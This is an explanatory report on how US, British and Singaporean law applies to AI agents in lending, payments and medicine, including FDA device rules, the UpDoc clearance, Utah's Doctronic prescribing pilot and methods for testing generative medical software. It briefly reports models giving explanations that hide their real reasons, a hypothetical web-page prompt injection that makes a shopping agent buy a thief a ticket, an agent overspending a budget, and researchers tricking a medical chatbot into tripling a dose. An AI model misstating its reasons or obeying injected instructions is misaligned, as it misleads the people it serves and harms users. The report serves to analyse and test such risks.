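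Turpin, Michael and colleagues demonstrated this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples, and reordered the options in the examples so that the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, including when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. Newer models may give more accurate explanations, but a lender would need evidence about the model it uses.

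A lender can get some evidence of an agent's reasons by experiment. Suppose the agent refuses a bartender and gives insufficient income as the reason. The lender runs the same application 200 times and gets 160 refusals (80%), then changes only the occupation, to teacher, and gets 60 refusals (30%) in another 200 runs. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 10 percentage points, so occupation was very probably a principal reason, and the notice to the applicant was wrong. The method is limited because an application contains many facts, which may matter only in combination, and because the model could still infer the occupation from the employer's name.

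The wording of the official interpretation is also somewhat hard to apply when an agent decides alone. Regulation B treats any way of judging applicants other than a statistically sound scoring system as "judgmental", which would probably include a language model. For judgmental systems, the reasons must relate to what was "actually reviewed by the person making the decision", and here there is no such person. A court would probably treat the lender as the person, since the Act places the duty on the lender anyway.

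It seems reasonable to expect more evidence about how an agent makes credit decisions than about how a human loan officer does, because more is available. Loan officers also rationalise, and nobody makes lenders run experiments on them, but a lender can easily give an agent the same application 200 times with one word changed, which it can't do with an officer. A cautious lender can avoid most of the problem by basing the decision on a conventional score and using the agent only to collect documents and answer questions.

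### A $400 flight that costs $4,000

Regulation E, under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. It limits a consumer's losses from an "unauthorized electronic fund transfer", which is one that a person other than the consumer initiates "without actual authority" and from which the consumer receives no benefit.

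The limits depend on how quickly the consumer tells the bank. Someone who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering the loss is liable for at most $50. After that, liability can rise to $500. Suppose a thief takes $4,000 on the day the owner notices the card is missing, and another $300 five business days later. An owner who reports the loss the next day loses $50. One who waits until after the second theft loses $350, which is $50 plus the $300 that an earlier report would have prevented. If the second theft had been $3,000, the owner who waited would lose $500.

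Under the third limit, a consumer has 60 days after the bank sends a statement to report any unauthorised transfer it shows. If the consumer misses that deadline, there is no cap on their liability for later losses that a timely report would have prevented.

Suppose a traveller stores a debit card with an agent and asks it to buy a flight for up to $400, but the agent buys a $4,000 ticket. Whether the traveller can recover the money from the bank depends on the meanings of "person" and "authority".

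Regulation E defines a person as a natural person or an organisation, and an agent is neither. A court could treat the agent as the traveller's tool, like a browser. The traveller would then have initiated the payment, so it would not be unauthorised. Or the court could find that the company running the agent initiated the payment. A company is a person under the regulation, so the court would then have to decide whether it had authority.

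The traveller authorised the company to spend only $400 but probably owes the whole $4,000 on either reading, and the $50 and $500 limits do not apply. The definition of an unauthorised transfer excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer has given the card or code, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. The official interpretation of Regulation E considers a family member or co-worker who is allowed to use a card and goes too far, and it makes the consumer "fully liable". The CFPB did not include this interpretation among the documents it withdrew in 2025, and NCLC lists it as unchanged.

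The result could differ if the facts did.

| What happens | Likely position under Regulation E |
|---|---|
| The agent misreads the budget and uses the stored card | The traveller owes $4,000 |
| The traveller tells the bank to refuse the agent's payments, but one goes through | Unauthorised, if the company behind the agent counts as the person who paid |
| A thief hides instructions on a web page, and the agent buys the thief a ticket | Probably unauthorised, though the bank may argue that the traveller furnished the card to the agent |
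| The agent finds another card number in the traveller's email and uses that | Unclear, because the traveller never handed over that card but did give access to the email |

Paying by credit card may not protect a user whose agent overspends. Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, caps the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, but use is authorised if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. An agent that uses a card its user stored for shopping will usually appear to have authority, whatever budget the user gave it.

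The rule about family members makes sense because the cardholder chose the person, knows them and can ask for the money back, while the bank knows nothing about the arrangement. An agent's user also chose the agent, but has little idea how often it misreads a budget. Making banks pay would not clearly be better, because they would be insuring software they neither chose nor tested, and many would respond by blocking agents. The company that runs the agent is in the best position to prevent such mistakes, but Regulation E does not make it pay for them, so the traveller would have to seek compensation under the contract with that company or general liability law.

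The CFPB does not appear to have published a view on how "person" and "authority" apply to AI agents. In April 2025, however, the card networks Visa and Mastercard both announced programmes in which an agent pays with a token, a substitute for the card number that the network can tie to that agent. If the traveller can attach a $400 limit to the token and the network enforces it, the $4,000 payment fails and the question of authority does not arise. The networks also promise cardholders zero liability for unauthorised purchases, but that promise still depends on what counts as unauthorised. Regulation E lets a bank agree to bear more of the loss than the regulation requires, so a bank could resolve the flight case without any change in the law by promising to refund anything an agent spends above a registered limit.

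### Britain and Singapore

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, relies on broad duties and has said that it does not plan extra rules for AI. The main duty is the Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and, among other things, to avoid causing them foreseeable harm. Because the duty applies to the firm and concerns outcomes, it matters much less whether a human had the incentive or made the recommendation. A British firm whose agent steered retired customers into an expensive in-house fund would have to justify the results.

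The FCA combines this with personal responsibility. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a firm must make named executives responsible for particular parts of its business. The FCA can take action against an executive who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. This suits agents quite well, because the regulator can examine what the executive did to control an agent without knowing why the agent acted as it did. But "reasonable steps" is hard to define for a technology with so little settled practice. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for waiting to see what would happen. It asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how its consumer rules apply to AI and what it expects of senior managers.

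The FCA's position had not changed by 31 March 2026, when it and three other British regulators published a joint paper on agents, summarised by the law firm Reed Smith (2026). The four regulators agree that most agents fall within existing frameworks, and they set out five levels of autonomy, from a reactive tool to a system that needs little human input. Broad duties don't settle every case, however. Under Britain's separate law on unauthorised payments, whether a payment was authorised depends on whether the payer consented in the way agreed with the bank, so a British traveller with a £4,000 ticket would face much the same argument as an American one.

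In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines specifically for AI. They would apply to all financial institutions and expressly cover generative AI and agents. A firm would keep an inventory of its AI and grade each use by its possible impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. Controls such as testing, human oversight and monitoring would be proportionate to the grade, and the board and senior management would be accountable for all of this. Much of the proposal resembles the parts of the American guidance on bank models that don't depend on numerical output.

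Such guidelines are not law in Singapore, but MAS considers how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risk. They would do little to settle who pays for the wrong flight, because they cover how a firm manages AI, not what it owes a particular customer. The consultation closed on 31 January 2026, and the draft would give firms 12 months to comply once MAS issues the final version.

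## When is a language model a medical device?

Whether United States law treats a product as a medical device depends on its intended use, meaning what its maker offers it for. The law therefore covers an app that only adjusts insulin doses but may not cover a general chatbot that will discuss any illness. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law, has cleared an insulin app whose maker says it uses language models. Utah has allowed an AI system to renew prescriptions, treating it more like a doctor than a device.

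### Intended use and the software that Congress excluded

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device mainly as an instrument, machine or similar article intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A thermometer is therefore a medical device if its maker sells it for detecting fevers, but not if the maker sells it for cooking. The FDA infers intent mostly from labels and advertising, though it can also consider the product's design and how the maker sells it. Software that writes text can be a device because this definition, unlike the American definition of a bank model, doesn't require a numerical output.

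In December 2016, Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device in the 21st Century Cures Act to exclude software for running a health facility, encouraging a healthy lifestyle, keeping patient records, and processing or displaying clinical data. A lawyer interviewed for FDAnews' *Software Exclusions, Breakthrough Devices Featured in 21st Century Cures Act* considered most of these exclusions uncontroversial, since a program like Microsoft Word is obviously not a medical device.

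Congress also excluded some software that helps clinicians make decisions, and this exclusion is harder to apply. The software has to meet four criteria, which the FDA explains in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

| To stay outside device law, the software must | An example from the guidance that fails |
|---|---|
| Not analyse medical images, or signals from tests and sensors | Software that looks for abnormalities in a scan |
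| Work with medical information, such as records and clinical guidelines | Software that reads a file of a patient's genetic variants |
| Support a health professional's decision without directing it | An app that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose for the patient |
| Let the professional check the basis of each recommendation | A ranking of depression treatments that omits the full studies behind it |

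The third criterion matters most for chatbots because only software for professionals can satisfy it. The FDA says that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device.

The fourth criterion is about whether the doctor can check the advice. This is awkward for language models, because the explanation a model writes may not describe how it reached its answer, as with refusals of credit. A model that cites the guideline it followed and the patient's relevant test results could still arguably pass, even if nobody knows how it works inside. An agent that orders the drug itself would have much more trouble, because the FDA considers how automated the software is and the doctor would have nothing to review beforehand.

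### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA revised its guidance on decision support and on wellness products on 6 January 2026. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that it did so without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

Under the 2022 guidance on decision support, software that gave a doctor a single answer instead of a list of options was a device. The FDA still thinks such software fails the third criterion, but it no longer intends to enforce the law against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Some risk scores can now reach doctors without FDA review too. A program may predict a patient's future risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking history and similar facts, but not the risk of trouble in the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger point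 out that the FDA doesn't say where it draws the line between the two. They also note that the agency can change its mind later, because it only chose not to enforce the rule and didn't reinterpret it.

Under the revised guidance, developers can also give less detail about how their software works. A summary of the general approach can be enough, which helps companies whose methods are secret or hard to explain. Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* (2026), a law firm's analysis, predicts that this flexibility will be valuable to makers of AI chatbots. That is probably right for chatbots that advise doctors, but those that advise patients gain nothing from it because they fail the third criterion.

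The wellness guidance covers low-risk products on which the FDA does not enforce its medical device rules. In July 2025 the agency sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes a fitness band that estimates blood pressure. The agency argued that a blood pressure reading is "inherently associated" with diagnosing disease, whatever the company says the reading is for. Six months later it reversed itself. A band may now report blood pressure if its maker offers the readings only for wellness and has validated them. The band may suggest seeing a doctor when a reading is out of range, but it may not call the reading abnormal.

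How a maker describes a chatbot can also determine whether it is a medical device. According to Honigman, the policy allows a claim to help someone "live well with type 2 diabetes", but a claim to treat the disease would bring the product under device law. The chatbot could hold much the same conversation about diet under either description.

Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner, presented the two documents as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation". The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) argues that the decision support guidance is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. The statute and the four criteria haven't changed, but the guidance can still be deregulatory in practice, because a company that no longer expects enforcement has little reason to apply for clearance.

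### Why a general chatbot can stay outside

Suppose a man with type 2 diabetes asks a general chatbot whether to raise tonight's insulin, and it suggests two more units. The chatbot's maker sells it as an assistant for letters, homework and holidays, and tells users not to rely on it for medical advice. On the usual reading, the chatbot has no medical intended use, so it isn't a device. Another company's app that only calculates insulin doses for patients is a device, even though the chatbot can do the same calculation and many other things that nobody has checked.

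This rule is sensible, because if the possibility of medical use were enough, search engines, spreadsheets and textbooks would all need clearance. But it also gives makers an incentive to be vague. A company that tests its chatbot on diabetes and advertises the results becomes more likely to be regulated, while a competitor that says nothing about diabetes avoids regulation.

Many people talk about their mental health with chatbots that are not regulated as medical devices. OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide. The law firm Steptoe notes that the FDA has authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of them for mental health.

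Chatbots built specifically for health are in a weaker legal position than general ones. Their makers can't plausibly say that the product has nothing to do with illness, and the decision support exclusion doesn't cover advice to patients. They have to keep to wellness claims or hope that the FDA won't act. That hope is reasonable, because the agency has long applied its powers to only a subset of the software that meets the definition of a device, as it explained in its *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2019). So device law probably covers some health chatbots that appear to be outside it, and the FDA has left them alone.

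### UpDoc, a dose calculator that talks

UpDoc is a prescription app for adults with type 2 diabetes. A doctor enters a treatment plan, including the starting dose, the maximum dose and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports blood sugar readings, meals and symptoms by typing or speaking, and the app replies with insulin instructions that follow the plan. On 25 June 2026, the company announced that the FDA had cleared the app as the first medical software to use "patient-facing large language models" (UpDoc, 2026).

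The FDA had cleared a product called UpDoc six months earlier. Its database entry, the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* for K253281, shows that the agency received the application on 29 September 2025 and cleared it on 23 December, 85 days later. Steptoe treats this as the clearance announced in June, but Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy that helps companies get clearance, could not rule out that the announcement referred to a second, unpublished one.

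Moderate-risk devices usually take the 510(k) route. The maker must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate, rather than prove from scratch that it is safe and effective. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. If no suitable predicate exists, the maker can use the slower De Novo route, in which the FDA creates a new category and writes requirements for it.

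UpDoc's predicate was the d-Nav System, which also tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take under a doctor's plan. The FDA classed UpDoc as a "Calculator, Drug Dose", a product type it files under a regulation for a "predictive pulmonary-function value calculator". UpDoc has nothing to do with lungs, but the regulation briefly describes a calculator that works from equations, and the FDA had already put other dosing software under it.

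The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, its public account of the review, marks clinical studies as "not applicable", which is common on this route. The FDA relied instead on software documents and on tests of whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely. The summary lists a component called "Conversation Service (UpDoc Agent)" but does not mention a language model. The FDA also approved a plan for future changes, provided that every change keeps the "deterministic insulin dosing logic", which means that the same readings must always produce the same dose.

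This condition is why the product could fit the old category. Judging by the public record, the language model most likely handles the conversation and ordinary code calculates the dose. The output that matters is a number, which a tester can compare with the dose the doctor's rule requires.

The calculation can still be wrong if the software gets the wrong information from the conversation. Suppose a doctor's rule is to add two units when the average of the last three morning readings is above 130. The patient's readings are 124, 126 and 115, which average about 122, so the dose should stay the same. If the software transcribes "one-fifteen" as "one-fifty", the average becomes 133 and the code adds two units, correctly applying the rule to the wrong number. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar. Innolitics similarly says the main risk is that the model will fail to extract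 and pass on the right facts. The FDA has considered errors of this general kind, since its conditions for future changes require data from new sources to match manually entered values exactly. The public summary doesn't show how often the original version misrecognizes what a patient says.

In 2023, Stanford researchers published a randomised trial of related software, a voice-based AI for managing insulin. But they finished the trial in December 2022, more than a year before UpDoc publicly described its use of language models, so it isn't direct evidence about the models in the product.

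Putting UpDoc in an old category was reasonable for a product this narrow. The company got an answer in under three months, and the FDA had reviewed the dosing rules before patients used the product. But a regulation written for calculators contains no requirements about conversation, and a doctor reading the FDA's summary would not learn that the product uses a language model, or which one. UpDoc can also serve as the predicate for the next product. Steptoe expects companies to give the model slightly more of the decision with each new product. Since each product only has to resemble an earlier one, several small steps could add up to a large one, unless the FDA decides at some point that the newest product raises a different question of safety.

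The FDA authorises a product for a particular purpose. It authorised UpDoc to calculate insulin doses, not to answer whatever a patient asks, so the clearance can be consistent with the agency's statement to the Associated Press in July 2026 that it had authorised no AI chatbots, which The Next Web's *Utah let an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor* reports. The FDA doesn't yet label devices by the kind of AI they contain, so nobody can count the cleared devices that contain a language model by searching its records. On its list of AI-enabled devices, quoted in IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device*, the agency says only that it will "explore methods to identify and tag" those that contain foundation models.

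### Utah treats the AI as a practitioner

UpDoc's approach works only for tasks that can be reduced to a rule a doctor sets in advance, and many medical tasks can't be. Bressman (2026) argues in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that the FDA's framework suits tools with a narrow use, such as software that reads one kind of scan. A single generative model can interpret test results, adjust drugs and counsel patients, which makes it look more like a human practitioner. In the United States, the states license practitioners, while the federal government regulates devices.

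A Utah law lets an AI policy office and the relevant regulator jointly suspend certain rules for a company's experiment. The state used this law to let a company called Doctronic renew prescriptions by AI. State Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored the law, described the principle as "doctor, not device" in the Utah Department of Commerce's press release *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*.

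The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. For 12 months, the state's licensing division will not punish the unlicensed practice involved in having an AI renew prescriptions. It also won't discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI handled. Patients keep their right to sue the company.

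A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The AI checks a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and whether the medicine still works. It can renew prescriptions for roughly 190 drugs, including the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances, and it refers anything unusual to a physician.

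The physician's role in the pilot shrinks in three stages.

| Physician's role | Renewals covered |
|---|---|
| Approves each renewal before it goes out | First 250 patients |
| Reviews each one afterwards | Next 1,000 patients |
| Reviews a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month |

These numbers are enough to catch common mistakes but not rare ones. If physicians found no serious error in Doctronic's first 250 patients, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2%. After 1,250 patients without an error, it could still be as high as about 0.24%. If the AI then renewed 10,000 prescriptions a month and made a dangerous mistake in ten of them, a 5% sample would miss all ten mistakes in about 60% of months. The agreement lists what Doctronic has to measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no pass mark for moving to the next stage.

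### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state asking it to suspend the Doctronic pilot. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after it was made. They also argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because somebody has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and judge whether the dose is still right. Without contact with a physician, they wrote, patients might "remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years", according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026).

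The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a licensed physician was still approving every renewal, that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. They offered to share data with the board and said the AI office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

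The reply is convincing about the first stage, when the AI is essentially preparing paperwork for a physician. It applies less to the third, the one that worried the board. But the board's comparison is a little generous to doctors. Doctronic points out in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, and an AI that asks eight sets of questions every time might notice more than a hurried doctor.

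There isn't much evidence on either side yet. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its pilot page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it knew of no serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits. By then, security researchers had tricked Doctronic's public chatbot into tripling a dose of pain medication, though Axios reports that the renewal system has some safeguards the public chatbot lacks. In July, physicians were still approving every renewal.

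### Who has authority over an AI that prescribes?

Utah and Doctronic say that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate. States do decide who may prescribe, but device law can still apply, just as the FDA regulates the X-ray machines that state-licensed radiologists use. Bressman argues that Doctronic's renewal system is a device under the FDA's guidance, and the guidance's sentence about software for patients supports him. Utah can't waive federal law in any case, and its agreement makes Doctronic responsible for getting any federal permits it needs.

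Doctronic's best argument that its software is not a medical device may depend on the stage of the pilot. While a physician approves each renewal, the company can argue that the software only supports a professional, who can check the basis of the recommendation. That argument becomes very hard to make once the prescription goes straight to the pharmacy.

A bill in Congress would let AI systems prescribe with a state's approval. Bressman takes this as a sign that the law is at least unsettled, although legislators sometimes propose bills to confirm what is already legal. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), so the question has little practical effect for now. But that doesn't legally protect Doctronic if a later commissioner takes a different view.

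States can also use the practitioner analogy against AI companies. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI for the unauthorised practice of medicine, alleging that its chatbots posed as licensed psychiatrists. Illinois and Rhode Island have banned AI therapy.

Bressman would go further than Utah and create a proper licence for clinical AI, with common entry standards and continuing supervision under a central authority. A licence would suit a system with many skills better than a device category that describes one task. But medical licensing assumes that a doctor's performance on a sample of cases predicts how she will handle the rest, and that she will be much the same doctor next month. A language model can pass the exam and then fail on an easy case, its developer can replace it overnight, and one flaw can affect every patient it is used to treat. Bressman accepts that board-style exams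 are no longer a meaningful test and wants regulators to measure such weaknesses before deployment. Like the FDA, a licensing board would then have to work out how to test a system that can respond to almost anything.

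## How can a device regulator test a system with open-ended outputs?

Companies usually test medical software on a sample of cases for which experts already know the right answers. The FDA doubts that this will work for generative AI. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an FDA discussion paper of 18 August 2026, is the most detailed official attempt to find a replacement. It suggests testing products somewhat as medical schools and licensing boards test doctors. The paper is not guidance, even in draft, and does not change any company's duties.

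### Testing against known answers

Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. It collects 1,000 scans from several hospitals, and a panel of radiologists agrees on which show bleeding. If the panel finds bleeding in 200 scans and the software flags 190 of those, its sensitivity is 95%. Each scan has one right answer, and the software has only two possible outputs.

A product that talks with patients is much harder to test. Twenty symptoms, each present or absent, make about a million combinations, and the patient's age, other drugs and choice of words add more. The FDA says the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

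A test sample doesn't have to cover every possible output. A pollster can estimate a vote from 1,000 people whether the country has 5 million voters or 500 million. But before launch nobody knows what patients will ask, so nobody can draw a representative sample of their questions. Many different replies to the same question may be acceptable, so somebody has to mark each one, as with a bank's complaints agent. A sample of ordinary size is also unlikely to reveal rare mistakes, which can be fatal in medicine.

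### Two axes of risk

The FDA suggests that the evidence it asks for would depend on where each product function falls on a grid, as Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains. One axis is what the function does. It runs from functions that give information without steering anyone, such as a heart disease risk score, to those that direct the user towards an action, then those that act under a clinician's supervision, and finally those that act alone. The other axis is how much harm would follow if somebody relied on a wrong output.

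Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low on the grid, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, even though the software only gives advice in both cases. Software that prescribes antibiotics by itself for a confirmed strep infection ranks below software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke by itself. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid with ISO 14971, the international standard on device risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The less oversight a function has, the more likely it is that a wrong output will hurt someone.

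The FDA would classify a function by its substance. An instruction with "talk to your doctor" added is still an instruction. A conversation that begins with general information can end in advice to change a dose, so reviewers would consider where realistic conversations lead. They would also fail a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital.

These principles are sensible, but a company can't yet use them to work out what it has to do. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA does not say how much testing each part of the grid requires, or how the grid relates to the three legal classes of device. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. It also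 warns that companies will design products around the boundary if a small difference in description leads to a much heavier burden. Makers of wellness products already choose their wording to avoid heavier regulation.

### An exam modelled on medical training

The FDA would test a range of skills, as a medical licensing board does, and infer from the results how a product will handle everything else. It would test the product as patients or clinicians will use it, not the foundation model alone, because the instructions and restrictions a company adds also affect the replies.

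The first stage is benchmarking, which means running the product through large sets of test cases without involving patients in care. The FDA lists ten elements and would choose among them based on the product's intended use and risk.

| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Emergencies | How soon the product tells someone to get help, and whether it does so too rarely or too often |
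| Safety | Scope | Whether manipulation or a long conversation can draw it into other tasks, and whether it refuses proper requests |
| Safety | Calibration | False confidence about contested or outdated information |
| Clinical skill | Knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
| Clinical skill | Gathering information | Useful follow-up questions, and no rush to a diagnosis |
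| Clinical skill | Numbers | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Clinical skill | Communication | Plain language, empathy, no coercion, and whether users trust it too much |
| Generalisability | Consistency | Similar results across repeated runs, rewordings and long conversations |
| Generalisability | Subgroups | Performance across demographic groups, dialects, accents and levels of literacy |
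| Agents | Conduct when acting | Plans within safe limits, recognition of faulty tools, and a human check before irreversible steps |

The list is useful because it breaks one unmanageable test into smaller ones, some of which have right answers. A dose for a 20-kilogram child is either right or wrong, so a computer can check thousands of such answers overnight. Other tests, such as whether a reply was empathetic, still require judgement.

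The element for agents is the least developed. Suppose an agent that manages blood pressure drugs requests a patient's potassium level from a laboratory system and receives last year's result. A tester can set up that fault and see whether the agent detects the old date before it orders a drug. Testers have to run whole tasks as well as single steps, because small failure rates add up. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes a 20-step task without a mistake only 98% of the time, if the failures are independent. Covington notes that the FDA proposes no separate framework for agents and asks whether they need additional checks.

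The FDA wants outputs marked against criteria fixed in advance, by markers who are independent of both the company and the developer of the foundation model. It says the same independence would apply if the marker were a language model. Innolitics, which builds such tests for clients, takes this to mean that the FDA would accept a language model as a marker. It suggests having people mark 1,000 reports and using those to train a model that marks the rest. This would save a lot of money, but a marker with the same weaknesses as the product would miss the mistakes those weaknesses cause, even if a different company made the marker.

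The FDA also recognises that a foundation model may have seen a public benchmark's questions in training, that most products may score near the top, and that the questions may not reflect real patients. A shared exam would let reviewers compare products, as Innolitics hopes, but somebody would have to keep the questions secret and replace them regularly, as licensing boards do.

The Chamber dislikes the word "competency", which it thinks suggests human-like ability, and wants tests of the particular tasks a device will perform. This is closer to the FDA's position than it sounds, because the FDA would choose elements to match the product's intended use. They differ on how far good results on tested tasks justify trusting a device with untested ones. Without generalising from test results, a regulator would have to test every kind of input. But generalising freely assumes that software fails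 where people do, which is often untrue.

### Confirming the results in clinical conditions

Benchmarks may not show how a product performs with real users, so the FDA lists five forms of clinical confirmation, from least to most rigorous. The five forms might look like this for a product that advises people with chest pain.

| Form | What the company would do |
|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Run the product on records of last year's callers |
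| Shadow deployment | Run it on today's calls but hide its replies from patients and staff |
| Standardised patients | Have trained actors describe symptoms to it |
| Clinician adjudication | Have clinicians judge its performance in real cases |
| Prospective study | Follow patients who use it, sometimes in a randomised trial |

The cheaper methods can't fully test a conversation. Last year's records contain only callers' answers to the nurse's questions, so they don't show how a caller would have answered a different question from the product. Shadow deployment has the same gap, because nobody sees the product's questions. Actors can answer any question, but unlike a frightened patient, they know which illness they are portraying.

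The FDA says that not every product would need a prospective study. For replies with no single right answer, it suggests comparing the product with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. It has not worked out how many cases a company would need, and asks for advice. Lenz thinks the methods are reasonable and familiar from other devices, but expects the difficulty to be sample size.

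### How many clean cases rule out a rare error?

Suppose a product makes a serious error in a fraction *p* of cases. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a tester sees no errors, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the largest value at which that result would still have a 5% chance. For small *p*, this bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

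| Independent cases without a serious error | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A company that wants to show fewer than 1 serious error in 10,000 cases needs to test about 30,000 cases with no serious errors. If one error turns up, it needs about 47,000 cases. At five minutes per reply, a clinician would need 2,500 hours to mark 30,000 replies, which is more than a year's work.

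Large test sets can also be weaker than they look. A company might write 300 patient histories and reword each one 100 times, for 30,000 runs. But if errors depend on the medical facts and not on the wording, the company has tested only 300 cases, and finding no errors rules out only error rates above 1%. An automated judge that misses errors also weakens the result. If it catches 80% of serious errors and flags none in 30,000 independent cases, the test rules out only rates above 1 in 8,000.

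Testing can require fewer cases if it focuses on the conversations where serious errors could occur. If these were only the 2% that involve an emergency, an overall error rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 1 in 200 among emergencies, and 600 emergency cases without a serious error would be enough. The FDA's grid is therefore useful for designing tests as well as for deciding how many to require. But this approach works only for foreseen dangers, and some of the worst errors in open-ended software will probably occur in conversations that looked harmless.

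The choice of standard matters even more, and the FDA does not specify an acceptable error rate. If the median clinician made a serious error in 1 case in 100, a company could show that its product was no worse by testing it on 300 cases without a serious error. But a product that made a serious error in only 1 conversation in 10,000 would still make 100 serious errors in a month with a million conversations.

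### When the model changes after the test

Those 30,000 cases are evidence about the version the company tested. When the vendor of the foundation model updates it, the company can't count those cases as evidence about the new version unless it assumes that the two versions behave alike, and the update may have changed the behaviour that matters. The FDA asks how companies could detect and respond to such updates, for instance through contracts or technical controls.

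A company can ask its vendor to keep the old version running, though vendors eventually retire old models. It can also repeat its benchmarks, and in 2024 the founder of Innolitics suggested rerunning a test every night to catch unannounced changes to a vendor's model. A nightly test of 1,000 cases would almost certainly reveal an update that caused serious errors in 1 case in 100. If the update caused serious errors in only 1 case in 10,000, the test would miss it about 90% of the time, and running the same cases again the next night would add little chance of catching it.

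Companies also change their own products, and device law lets them have some of those changes reviewed in advance. A maker normally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so a maker that keeps retraining its AI software could have to file one application after another. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what results it requires. The FDA reviews the plan along with the original application, and the maker can then release any change that follows the plan without applying again.

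The company with the brain scan software might plan to retrain it for a new brand of scanner and promise to release the new version only if it reaches 95% sensitivity on 500 scans from that brand. If the new version reaches only 91%, the company keeps the old one on sale. In its guidance, the FDA (2024) says such plans are often the least burdensome way to support repeated improvement while keeping reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.

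The FDA accepted plans of this kind before any statute mentioned them. According to Covington, it did so in individual decisions as early as 2020, between its 2019 discussion paper and its 2021 action plan. Congress authorised the plans in December 2022, and the guidance for AI devices followed. Covington suggests that policy on generative AI could develop the same way, with formal guidance still months or years off. In that case, companies would learn what the FDA wants by reading one another's clearances, although the public summaries may omit what they most need to know.

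The FDA mentions a change control plan as one way to handle retesting. Such a plan works poorly when a vendor updates its foundation model, because the device maker can't describe in advance a change that the vendor will choose. The maker could instead describe the test, and promise to adopt any new model that matches the old one on the original benchmarks. The safety of each update would then depend on those benchmarks, which are weakest at finding rare errors.

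### Files from foundation model developers

A device maker could target its tests better if it knew more about the foundation model. The FDA therefore suggests that model developers voluntarily send it a confidential file describing the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and its safeguards, along with a commitment to announce updates. With the developer's permission, a device maker could refer to the file in its application without seeing the contents. Submitting the file would not get the model approved for any use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its own product works.

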